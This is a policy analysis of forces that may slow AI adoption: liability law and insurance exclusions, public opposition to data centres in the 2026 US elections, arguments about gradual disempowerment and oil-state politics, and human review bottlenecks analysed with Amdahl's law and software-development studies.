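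The directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had passed theirs by late summer 2026, and five countries had made no visible progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, as the governing coalition announced in *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had not put a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Countries also differ on the state-of-knowledge defence, which Finland excludes and Germany keeps.

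### Insurers pull back

Insurers can respond faster than courts. Most business policies renew every year, so an insurer that sees claims rising can raise its price or withdraw cover within about twelve months.

Until recently, ordinary business policies often covered AI by default because nobody had thought to exclude it. In January 2026 the organisation that writes standard policy forms for American insurers introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes a general liability policy's cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. The insurer Berkley has an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports strong interest in the standard exclusions, but Joe Lam, who helped write them, did not know in July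 how many insurers were using them.

Lawsuits are one reason for the interest in AI liability and insurance. Insurance Journal cites a study by the broker Gallagher that found AI-related suits rose 137% from 2024 to 2025. The largest categories it reports were patent claims (11.9% of cases) and copyright claims (11.2%), so the total is a poor measure of how many people AI has hurt.

AI exclusions in insurance policies have opposite effects on rich and poor firms. A bank that loses its AI cover has more reason to take care, because it must bear the whole loss itself. A start-up that could never have paid leaves its victims uncompensated, and no insurer checks its work. The start-up may lose customers, however, since Trout notes that large businesses practically require AI developers to carry general liability and cyber policies before buying from them.

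The exclusions are also broad. The standard definition of generative AI, reproduced in Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, covers any machine-learning system trained on data that can create content or responses. That includes a restaurant's menu-writing tool as well as a medical chatbot. Once in place, such a broad exclusion works more like fixed friction than a brake. Insurers would do more good by pricing each use separately, and some are trying to. *Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, points to new AI-specific cover from Munich Re and its subsidiary HSB.

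### When nobody made the decision

Suppose a clerk at an insurance company carelessly mixes up two patients' files and cancels the wrong person's health cover. The company is generally liable, because employers are responsible for their employees' negligence at work. If an AI agent makes the same mistake, the agent cannot be legally at fault, because it is not a legal person. The victim must instead show that the company itself was careless in choosing, testing or supervising the agent, which is much harder to prove from outside.

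Users of agents are hard to sue for a similar reason. Negligence covers only harm that the defendant could have foreseen, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt, which makes the resulting harm hard to foresee. The paper expects this difficulty to ease as the dangers become common knowledge. For example, a company that gives an agent access to its payment system in 2027 will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the agent paying the wrong person. Negligence is therefore weakest against new kinds of harm, when a quick response would be most useful.

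Long chains of agents also make liability harder to prove. One company's agent may instruct another's, which relies on data from a third. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that there may be no traceable causal connection between a decision and any particular human. If a claimant has to establish what went wrong at each of five steps, with an independent 80% chance of success at each, her chance of proving the whole chain is about 33%. Agents often leave detailed logs, which can be better evidence than a clerk's memory, but these help a victim only if a court can make the companies hand them over.

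Nguyen and colleagues tested where people shift blame when they cannot assign it to an AI. They asked 199 American adults to act as jurors in written cases, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, and to divide the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. About 36% of the participants gave the AI some of the blame. The researchers then told them that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the blame again. Some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user instead of the company in 27% to 73% of the cases in which the AI had received blame, depending on the method of counting.

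Small shifts like this can be expensive for victims. A victim with a $100,000 injury who is 10% at fault recovers $90,000 in most American states, but nothing in the few that still apply contributory negligence. The experiment was small, and real jurors hear evidence and argue with one another. Still, it suggests that automation can reduce what a company pays even when the jury agrees that something went badly wrong.

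Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care. A victim could then collect full damages from any one careless defendant, who would have to recover the other defendants' shares from them. The victim would not have to work out how to divide the blame among a chain of companies, but a rich company that was 1% at fault could end up paying for nearly everything.

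### When suing becomes cheap

Many people with good claims never sue because a lawyer would cost more than they could win. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) argues that the cost of establishing liability leads to systematic under-enforcement, so careless firms avoid paying for much of the harm they cause. If AI cut the cost of pursuing a $20,000 claim from $40,000 to $4,000, suing would become worthwhile. Automation would then strengthen liability as a brake, especially against small harms to many people.

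It is too early to say how large this effect will be. Gallagher's rising count of lawsuits does not show its size, because more use of AI would produce more lawsuits even if each cost as much as before. Companies can also use AI to contest every claim, and there is a limited number of judges to hear them. Cheap lawsuits may burden careful firms as well, since a bad claim costs no more to file than a good one.

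### When not using AI becomes negligent

Liability can also push firms towards automation. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), still a standard case in American law courses, Learned Hand's court held a tug owner liable for barges that two tugs lost in a storm off New Jersey in 1928. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a safety device.

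Driverless cars may soon raise the same question. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, as *Fortune* reported in November in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. If a taxi company paid $10 million a year in injury claims for its human drivers, it would pay $1.8 million for a driverless fleet as safe as Waymo's, assuming the same average cost per crash. Juries may well punish a machine's maker more heavily, as they punished Tesla, but the average award would have to be more than five times as large to cancel the saving.

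The figure comes from Waymo and depends on the company's estimate of how people would have driven the same roads. It applies to Waymo's cars in the places where they operate, and is weak evidence about other makers' systems or about freeways, from which California barred Waymo in November. It is also better evidence about injuries than about deaths. American drivers have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so they would have had only about three over this distance, too few for a precise comparison. A faulty software update could also affect the entire fleet on the same day, a risk that an average of past crashes does not capture. Even so, a reduction of 82% is large enough that the estimate could be well off and still show an improvement.

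W. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that malpractice law encourages doctors to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway, because a doctor who follows standard practice is usually safe from a lawsuit. But standard practice can change, and Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau predicted in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019) that malpractice law will come to require machine diagnosis once machines diagnose better than people.

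A legal duty to use AI reinforces itself. Each hospital that adopts a system makes adoption more normal, which makes the remaining hospitals look more careless. Where the machine is safer, patients benefit, which is the purpose of the law. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau worry that if hospitals stop employing people to make diagnoses, they may eventually lose the expertise needed to notice the machine's mistakes and to produce good data for training its successors. They suggest changing the law to keep doctors meaningfully involved, which would mean paying for people whose value may not be apparent until something goes wrong.

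Both American and European law slow this process a little. Florida courts judge a product by the state of the art when it was made, and under the European Union's directive a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. These rules protect makers of older products, but not necessarily a hospital that keeps using one.

### Losses too large for anyone to pay

The threat of damages cannot deter a firm from risking a loss much larger than the firm is worth. Insurance increases the amount a firm can pay, but cover is limited. Trout estimates that a single company can buy at most around $20 billion of cover, and that American property and casualty insurers have about $1.1 trillion of spare capital in total. He judged in 2025 that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could survive a $20 billion bill, but that most smaller AI developers could not. The leading developers have grown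 much larger since, so more of them could probably pay today. But ordinary policies almost certainly exclude the events that would produce the largest bills, such as war-like acts and the failure of critical infrastructure.

Some harms have no claimant. If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Much more commonly, the law gives people no right to compensation for what they have lost. A translator whose clients have all switched to AI has been harmed but has no legal claim, because competition is not a legal wrong.

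Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that when an AI system causes a harm that could easily have been far worse, courts should add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk the company took. Suppose a system has a 0.01% yearly chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, and a 10% yearly chance of a related failure that costs $20 million. The expected cost of the disaster is $100 million a year. Since the smaller failure would happen about once every ten years, a court would have to add $1 billion in damages each time to make the company bear that cost.

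That is 50 times the compensation. The US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce calls even Tesla's ratio of about five to one unconstitutional. Congress or the states might avoid this limit by creating a different kind of penalty, but a court would still need to estimate the odds of a disaster that has never happened. The penalty also wouldn't cover a catastrophe that no smaller accidents preceded.

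Trout favours compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks only. He argues that companies already lose customers over routine accidents but not over disasters that mainly hurt outsiders, and that young companies with confident founders tend to underrate such disasters. He would encourage the few leading developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Each would then have a financial reason to check on the others, and safety research that one company could not justify alone would pay for itself across the group. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned, since the developer would still bear its own losses.

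Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research. He acknowledges that insurers have sometimes made matters worse, for example by underpricing risks to win customers or by rewarding paperwork over safety. He also discusses the objection that insurance might crowd out direct regulation because politicians could treat the problem as solved. Pricing is an even harder problem, because insurers normally set premiums from records of past losses, and there is no record for the disasters that matter most here. A mutual with only a few members would also struggle to spread the risk, particularly if they all use similar methods and could suffer the same failure.

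For losses that no insurer could cover, Trout suggests that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers premiums based on the risk they create. There would be no payout after extinction, so the premium would in effect be a tax on risk, and the money could fund safety work. The tax would not require a claimant or a verdict, and it could take effect before any harm occurred. But officials would have to set the rate, and they would know far less than the developers about how dangerous the systems were.

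## Assessing public opposition

Public opposition can act on harms that liability misses. A translator who loses her clients to AI has nobody to sue, but she can still vote, object to a building permit or refuse to buy what AI produces. Opposition limits AI only after people have noticed a harm, blamed AI for it, organised and won a decision that somebody will enforce.

American opponents got that far in 2026. Their main target was data centres, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs.

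### From complaint to ballot

People can more easily notice a data centre, and know whom to blame for it, than a chatbot's bad advice, which is given in private. A data centre is an enormous building that may need new power lines and keep neighbours awake. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% opposed building one locally in March 2026, including 48% who were strongly opposed. By comparison, 53% opposed a local nuclear plant, and that figure has never passed 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001.

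Opposition grew over the following months. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports a rise from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July. These figures are lower than Gallup's, probably because respondents could say they neither supported nor opposed a data centre, as 25% did. The rise is therefore more informative than either percentage. TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) reports that only 4% were strongly in favour.

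Opponents also organised quickly. Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI consultancy 10a Labs, reports in *Q1 2026* (2026) that the number of active opposition groups more than doubled in three months. Its next count found 843 groups in 49 states, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). One petition against a project in Tennessee drew more than 500,000 signatures. The building trades unions campaigned in favour of construction.

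On 3 November, 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres went against development, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management figures that Cameron reports. Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, counts 46 of 47 for the year up to that point. At least 17 measures were outright bans on large data centres, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *The Great AI Trade + Blue Wave Mash-Up*.

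Democrats, several of whom had promised tougher rules, won both chambers of Congress. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) cites a *Newsweek* analysis in which the lawmakers who had most strongly supported faster building were the most likely to lose. This is weak evidence of public opposition to data centres, because many of those lawmakers may have been Republicans who would have lost anyway in a Democratic landslide.

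It is also hard to tell how much voters cared about data centres. Rike and Buchanan cite an exit poll in which 56% of respondents called them a major or crucial factor, but Associated Press' *AI data centres took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that they were not among the top issues for most voters. Both can be true, since a voter may call many issues major. Many candidates also presented data centres as part of a broader complaint about the cost of living.

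Politicians behaved as if the issue mattered. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, had wanted to "supercharge" the industry but was proposing more safeguards by October (Willis and Wintrode, 2026, *Moore wanted to ‘supercharge’ Maryland data centers. Now he’s changing course*).

### What opponents have blocked

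J.P. Morgan's strategist Stephanie Aliaga wrote after the election that the AI build-out had been on the ballot and lost. But she cautioned that earlier efforts to slow it had been temporary or had "struggled to advance", as Cameron reports. Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban. New York paused large new data centres, but *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found in August that governors and legislators elsewhere were reluctant to follow. Local pauses expire too. After the election, the city council of Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 to extend its pause, but only to the end of June 2027.

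Estimates of the effect on construction differ greatly. Data Center Watch counted 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. In the second quarter it counted 45 projects worth $68 billion, more than half of the large developments it began tracking in that period. Yet Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* puts the capacity held up by bans at 2.3 gigawatts, equal to about 6% of the 38 gigawatts due to come online in 2027.

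Part of the gap comes from what each figure counts. The larger totals include delayed projects as well as cancelled ones, and they also count projects that opponents stopped without a ban, for instance by persuading a council to refuse a permit. Many bans also cover places where nobody had proposed to build. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes local and state governments increasingly acting before a specific project arrives. Such bans delay no current projects, but they do rule out sites for future ones.

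The larger effects are still forecasts. In *What we just witnessed was an AI earthquake*, Curi (2026) reports that most American data centres due in 2027 are already under construction, but that nearly two-thirds of the capacity due in 2028 could face delays. Much depends on Texas, which accounts for 41% of that year's new capacity. Its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, campaigned on keeping a pause in place until the legislature deals with water, electricity, air and property rights. Most political analysts do not expect Democrats to block construction permanently.

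A vote in November 2026 that first affects buildings due in 2028 takes at least 14 months to work. That would be most of the roughly 17 months available to a brake when a problem doubles every year, and the building boom was already several years old when people voted. Elections can therefore work in time only if developers anticipate them. Some probably do, because they don't want to buy land for a project that the next council will refuse.

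Even a permanent ban on new data centres would leave AI in use. Residents of a town that refuses a data centre can still use chatbots, which run on computers elsewhere. If enough towns refuse, computing becomes scarcer and more expensive, which would slow adoption generally, but the customers who can pay least would drop out first. For example, a school might give up its AI tutor while an AI company continued to train its most powerful model.

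Projects can also move abroad. In the Dutch town of Zeewolde, the council approved a huge data centre for Meta in December 2021. The following March, a local party that opposed the project won the most votes in the municipal election, and Meta abandoned the site that July. By then, it had also announced a data centre at Talavera de la Reina in Spain. The Spanish project may not have been a direct replacement, but it shows that Meta had other places to build.

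Data center developers find it harder to move a project elsewhere as opposition spreads, just as a coast-wide contract stopped shipping companies from avoiding a strike in one port by using another. *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026) reports that many jurisdictions around the world had moratoriums by August 2026, and TechSpot reports opposition campaigns in Europe, Australia and South Africa. However, a developer can still build if just one region with enough electricity is willing to accept the project.

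### What the opposition senses

Opponents of data centres mostly object to the effects of the buildings rather than to AI itself. When Gallup asked them why they were opposed, half mentioned resource use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About a fifth worried about the local quality of life, and a similar share about economic costs such as higher utility bills. Most of the few remaining answers concerned AI. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, likewise links November's results to anger over utility costs and pollution.

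The two Annenberg Public Policy Center surveys show more clearly that opposition to local data centres differs from pessimism about AI. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points, but expectations of AI did not become significantly more negative, and the share who thought government had done too little to regulate it stayed at about two-thirds. Among people who used AI heavily, 29% expected it to harm the country, compared with 54% of people who never used it, but the two groups opposed local data centres almost equally, at 60% and 64%.

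This opposition fits the definition of a brake used so far, because more AI needs more data centres, and more data centres provoke more resistance. But the resistance depends on the amount of AI and hardly at all on how dangerous it is. A data centre that stores medical scans can use as much water as one that trains a model capable of designing weapons. A dangerous model also may not need a new data centre, since a company can run it on computers it already owns.

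Public opposition can also fade while the danger remains. Developers already plan their own power supplies and promote cooling systems that use less water. If they solved the water and power problems, built quieter machines and paid the neighbours' electricity bills, most of the objections Gallup recorded would lose their force, but the AI itself would be just as risky.

November's elections did, however, give some evidence of public views on AI itself. Curi reports that Democratic groups attacked Republican incumbents over a 2025 vote that would have weakened state AI laws, and that their candidates won seats in Ohio, Wisconsin, Arizona and Pennsylvania. Several advocates of AI safety also won or were about to win races. Anger over water bills may therefore have helped elect people who will regulate dangerous models. That would make data centres a useful but indirect route to AI policy,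 though legislators elected because of anger over utility bills may lose interest in AI once those costs fall.

### School bans and purchases

School districts can restrict the use of AI directly. Los Angeles, the second-largest district in the United States, blocked ChatGPT on its networks in December 2022, within weeks of the chatbot's release. New York City, the largest, did the same in January 2023 but lifted its block that May, after its schools chancellor concluded that the district had overlooked how the technology could help students and teachers. A district can act faster than a legislature, and its power over classrooms doesn't depend on whether the economy needs its pupils or their parents as workers.

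Both blocks responded to a harm that parents and teachers care about, but they applied to good and bad uses alike. A student probably learns more when AI explains a problem than when it solves it for her. A narrower rule could allow tutoring and ban ghostwriting, but teachers would find it harder to enforce. They can't enforce either rule at home, where much of the ghostwriting takes place.

Consumer choice has so far been the weakest way for public opposition to slow AI adoption. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 59% of adults had used AI at least a few times in the past month. Many of them also opposed a data centre nearby, so opposition to the buildings has not led to a general boycott. Refusing AI is inconvenient for the individual and does little to the seller unless many others join in. It's also impossible when customers can't tell that a company used AI. Switching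 from one chatbot to another takes business from one company but doesn't slow adoption.

### Whether institutions will still need people

Votes and permits work only if officials respond to them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that automation could weaken that response even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states currently serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
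2. People keep these systems in line explicitly, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. They also do so implicitly, because the systems need human labour and thought.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Some institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people. AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Failures spread. A company that grows rich from automation can spend its money on changing laws and public opinion, which helps it to automate more.
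6. If the systems drift together, people may lose the ability to command resources or influence events, perhaps permanently.

The argument about states depends mainly on the second and third steps. Governments have needed citizens to work, pay taxes and fight. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, attribute much of the growth of public education and political rights to this need. Even a totalitarian ruler needs people to staff his security forces. A government that was funded by taxes from AI companies and used machines for policing would need far less from its citizens, and could ignore them with little risk to itself.

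Kulveit and colleagues suggest that voters may be unable to stop automation from removing the brakes on AI adoption, even if they see it happening. They argue that companies under pressure to automate would use their growing wealth to influence the vote, and that rivals would displace anyone who held back. They admit they know of no plausible plan to prevent the whole process.

### The comparison with oil states

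In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine compare a future of automated work with states that live on oil revenue. Because a government funded by oil does not depend on its people for income, it has less reason to educate them, build a broad economy or share power. Drago and Laine fear that AI will give governments and companies the same independence from ordinary workers.

Political scientists disagree about how much oil harms democracy. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that those that relied on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after accounting for income and other differences. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that such comparisons may reflect other long-standing differences between countries. They followed individual countries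 over much longer periods and found no tendency for growing reliance on oil or minerals to lead to authoritarian rule.

Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil wealth did make a move to democracy less likely once governments gained control of their oil. Before the 1970s, foreign companies had taken much of the profit in many countries. If Andersen and Ross are right, the danger comes more from a government receiving the money directly than from the resource itself. Most AI profits go first to private companies, so a government would have to tax them and might come to depend on a handful of firms instead of on its citizens.

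There is stronger evidence that oil keeps dictatorships in place than that it destroys established democracies. Norway was a democracy long before it found large oil fields in 1969, and it has remained one. Alaska abolished its income tax in 1980 and funded its government largely from oil for decades without taking away anyone's vote, although a US state could hardly have done so.

Rulers who don't need their citizens' taxes may still need to prevent unrest. When protests spread across the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia's king promised roughly $130 billion in benefits, housing and jobs. The state barely needed its citizens' taxes, but it still paid for their consent. Citizens didn't gain the power to choose their government, however, and the bargain lasts only while the ruler fears unrest. AI might reduce that fear by replacing soldiers and police officers, which oil never did.

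### Votes that don't depend on being useful

The best reply to both arguments is that democracies already give votes and rights to people whose work nobody needs. Most retired Americans have left the labour market for good, yet they vote in large numbers. Social Security and Medicare, the main programmes for them, take up about a third of the federal budget. Few politicians would risk cutting retirees' pensions on the grounds that they have stopped working.

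Retired people do have allies, though, because most workers have parents and expect to grow old themselves. If AI did nearly all the work, people without jobs would be the majority and would need fewer allies to win an election, but they would still need people to carry out the result. A government that wanted to ignore a lost election would currently need thousands of election officials, judges, soldiers and police officers to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. So the vote may not depend on voters being useful to employers, but it does depend on the state needing people to enforce its decisions. Automating the police would put that protection at risk, while automating an accounts department would not.

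Critics have also attacked the first step of *Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that American institutions were already failing many people before AI arrived. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page give this view some support in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). Across 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002, they found that ordinary citizens' preferences had almost no independent influence after controlling for those of rich people and organised interests. But using the same data, Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien showed in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that rich and middle-income Americans agreed on about 90% of the questions, and that the rich won only slightly more than half the time when the two groups disagreed.

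If the critics are right, public opposition is a weaker brake today than Kulveit and colleagues assume. That would also weaken the second step of their argument. Governments needed ordinary people's labour throughout those years, so if governments ignored them anyway, that need gave them little protection, and losing it would change less than Kulveit and colleagues fear.

### Labour's share of income

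One measure of how much an economy depends on people is the share of its income they earn by working. Employees' pay and benefits make up roughly half of US gross domestic income. Kulveit and colleagues cite a share of about 60% that had been stable for over a century, but their measure also includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work.

A fall in workers' share of national income is a poor guide to whether people are losing power. Suppose national income rises from $100 to $110 and workers' pay rises from $50 to $54.60. Workers earn 9.2% more, but their share has fallen from 50% to 49.6% because profits grew faster. A boom in chip makers' profits could produce this result even if no firm needed fewer staff. The share has also been drifting down since about 1970, long before AI could have been responsible.

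It could also give a late warning. In a simplified projection by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise during early automation and collapse before it is complete. Government revenue may be a more direct indicator of political dependence. Individual income and payroll taxes supplied more than four-fifths of US federal revenue in 2024, although some of that was tax on investment income. If that share fell steadily while taxes on AI companies rose, the oil comparison would look more apt.

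### Dependence and persuasion

Opposition may weaken as people come to depend on AI, well before governments stop needing people. A family that relies on an AI system for medical advice will hesitate to support a law that shuts that system down. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, heavy users were more optimistic about AI's effect on the country, even after adjusting for age, party, education and income. This fits the explanation, but it may be that optimists choose to use AI more. There was also little sign in the survey that using AI softens opposition to data centres.

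Hospitals and public offices can also become dependent on AI. Once a city has closed its old benefits office and moved its claims to an AI system, switching that system off would leave claimants without money. This further limits how strong public opposition can become, because voters will tolerate only so much disruption to stop a harm. Governments could avoid this by keeping a working alternative, but they would have to pay for it during the years when it seemed unnecessary.

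AI also makes political persuasion cheaper. A campaign can use it to make dozens of versions of an advertisement for little more than the cost of one. Some uses are harmless, such as replacing stock footage, but a campaign can also use the same tools to fabricate a speech by an opponent.

Cheaper persuasion does not appear to have reduced opposition to data centres, since nearly every local ballot measure in 2026 went against development. It may work better on harms that voters can't check for themselves. Voters can see whether their electricity bills have fallen, so advertising is unlikely to mislead them about that, but it might convince them that a model they have never used is safe.

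### Job loss could strengthen opposition first

So far, opposition has grown without much job loss. If AI displaced workers quickly, many more people would have a reason to object to AI itself. In an October survey by the pension company TIAA, which Cameron cites, 40% of respondents already called AI in the workplace a threat to their retirement plans. A rise in US unemployment from 4% to 10% would put about 10 million more people out of work, and nearly all the adult citizens among them could vote.

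A simple model shows why opposition might grow and then fade. Let s be the share of people AI has displaced, and suppose that only they oppose it. Let v be the part of each person's political weight, such as a vote, that doesn't depend on anyone needing her work. The rest shrinks as the need for people shrinks. The total force of opposition is then

s × [v + (1 − v)(1 − s)]

| Share of people displaced (s) | Force if all political weight depends on being needed (v = 0) | Force if half of it does (v = 0.5) |
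|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.50 |

If all of people's weight depends on being needed, opposition peaks when AI has displaced half of them and falls to zero when it has displaced everyone. In general, the peak comes at s = 1/[2(1 − v)], where s is the share of people displaced and v is the share of their weight that doesn't depend on being needed. When v is a half or more, opposition keeps rising until everyone is displaced.

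Nobody has measured v, and it would fall if AI took over the work of the officials and police officers who carry out what voters decide. Suppose v starts at 0.5 and drops to 0.1 by the time AI has displaced three-quarters of people. The force would then be 0.24, compared with 0.47 if v had stayed at 0.5. It would also be lower than when AI had displaced only half of people. Displaced workers would have the most influence in the years when job losses were already severe but the state still relied on people to run it.

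## Assessing human bottlenecks in work and review

Governments need people to carry out their decisions, and most organisations depend on a few steps that a person must still do, such as checking a bridge design or approving a change to a bank's software. If work piles up at one of these steps, the human bottleneck can slow AI adoption even if nobody objects to AI.

### How a small human share limits the whole process

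Suppose an engineering firm takes ten weeks to design a bridge. Drafting and calculation take eight weeks, and a senior engineer then spends two weeks checking the result. If AI does the drafting and calculation ten times faster, the eight weeks shrink to 0.8 and the whole design takes 2.8 weeks, so the firm is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the check would still take two weeks, so the firm could be at most five times as fast.

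In general, if people do a share h of the work and machines speed up the rest by a factor of s, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / [h + (1 − h)/s]

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of work people still do | Speed-up if machines are 10 times faster | Speed-up if machines are 100 times faster | Limit, however fast the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
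| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |
| 0% | 10 | 100 | none |

If machines work 100 times faster than people, automating the first 80% of the work makes the whole process less than five times as fast. Automating the last 5% raises the speedup from about 17 times to 100 times. A bottleneck can therefore limit a process for years, and removing it can then produce most of the speedup at once.

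The pressure to remove the human step also grows as AI improves. Before AI, the senior engineer's check took 20% of the time needed to design a bridge. Once AI does the drafting, the check takes 71%, and an impatient client will blame her for nearly all the wait.

The fivefold limit assumes that the people AI frees from drafting can help with the checking. If only one engineer is qualified to check bridge designs and she already spent all her time checking them, the firm will finish no more designs a year than before, however fast it drafts them.

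### Weak links in economic models

Economists describe the same problem with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. When it is below 1, the inputs are weak links: plenty of one cannot replace the other. Suppose human work starts as a share h of the total and stays fixed while the machines' output grows without limit. If the elasticity σ is between 0 and 1, total output can grow by at most a factor of

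h^(−σ/(1 − σ))

With h at 20%, an elasticity of 0.5 gives the same fivefold limit as the bridge example. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) estimates an elasticity of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort at each stage of software production, which lowers the limit for a single stage to 1.7-fold. When the elasticity is 1 or more, there is no limit.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). They assume that tasks are weak links and that machines steadily take over more of them. What machines make becomes cheap, so a growing share of spending goes to the work people still do, and the pace of that work limits growth. If machines take over every task, including research, growth can accelerate without limit.

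In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti assume weak links both in making goods and in finding new ideas. They calibrate their model to American economic history, in which machines improved much faster than people did. In the model, growth accelerates over the coming decades, but slowly. This result depends on how well past automation predicts AI. If AI takes over the remaining tasks much faster than earlier machines took over tasks, the weak links will slow growth for less time.

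Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a simulation in which investment in computing power determines how many tasks AI can do. It assumes a fixed list of tasks, although Epoch AI acknowledges that new ones could appear. Displaced workers either move smoothly to the remaining tasks or leave the workforce for good. The engineering firm faced the same question of whether its drafters could help with the checking. An imaginary planner makes all the investment decisions for everyone's benefit. The frictions are mainly economic and physical, such as the cost of expanding quickly and limits on energy, rather than social.

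In these models, a task generally stays with people because machines can't yet do it well or cheaply enough. But a task that the law reserves for people stays with them however good AI becomes. The models also measure only how much work people complete, not whether an engineer who checks a bridge ever finds anything wrong with it.

### Where the speed went in software

The best evidence on bottlenecks so far comes from software, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record each step of the work. Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, between 2022 and 2026. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week of the previous year. A same-year comparison would have been less reliable, because many developers who seemed not to use AI may have been using it privately.

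The gains shrank at each step towards a finished product. With all three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. Commits, or saved sets of changes, rose by 180%, the number of projects they worked on by 50%, and releases, the packaged versions meant for users, by only 30%.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human work at the later stages, such as reviewing changes and launching apps. This probably explains much of it, but a team that publishes a new version every month may put more into each one, which a count of releases would miss. Lines of code also tend to overstate progress, since AI can write more code than a task needs. Evidence from four app marketplaces suggests that users have not gained much either. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their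 first three months has not. Some of the apps may be poor, and people have limited time to try new ones, a human bottleneck that software companies cannot automate.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly what happens at the review stage. It followed 802 developers at one mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of accepted code changes per engineer. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues whose AI use had not changed.

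Output per developer doubled by the tenth month. He et al. attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once, and the data cannot show how much of it AI caused. The typical change grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

But the firm's total proposed changes rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with written comments from a human fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review spread from about 19% of changes to 84%.

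These percentages understate the growth in unreviewed code because the total number of changes was also growing so fast. Of every 100 changes before the order, about 11 had no human reviewer. By April 2026, there were 310 changes for every 100 before the order, and about 99 of those 310 had no human reviewer. People were reviewing more than twice as many changes as before, but the number without a human reviewer had risen about ninefold.

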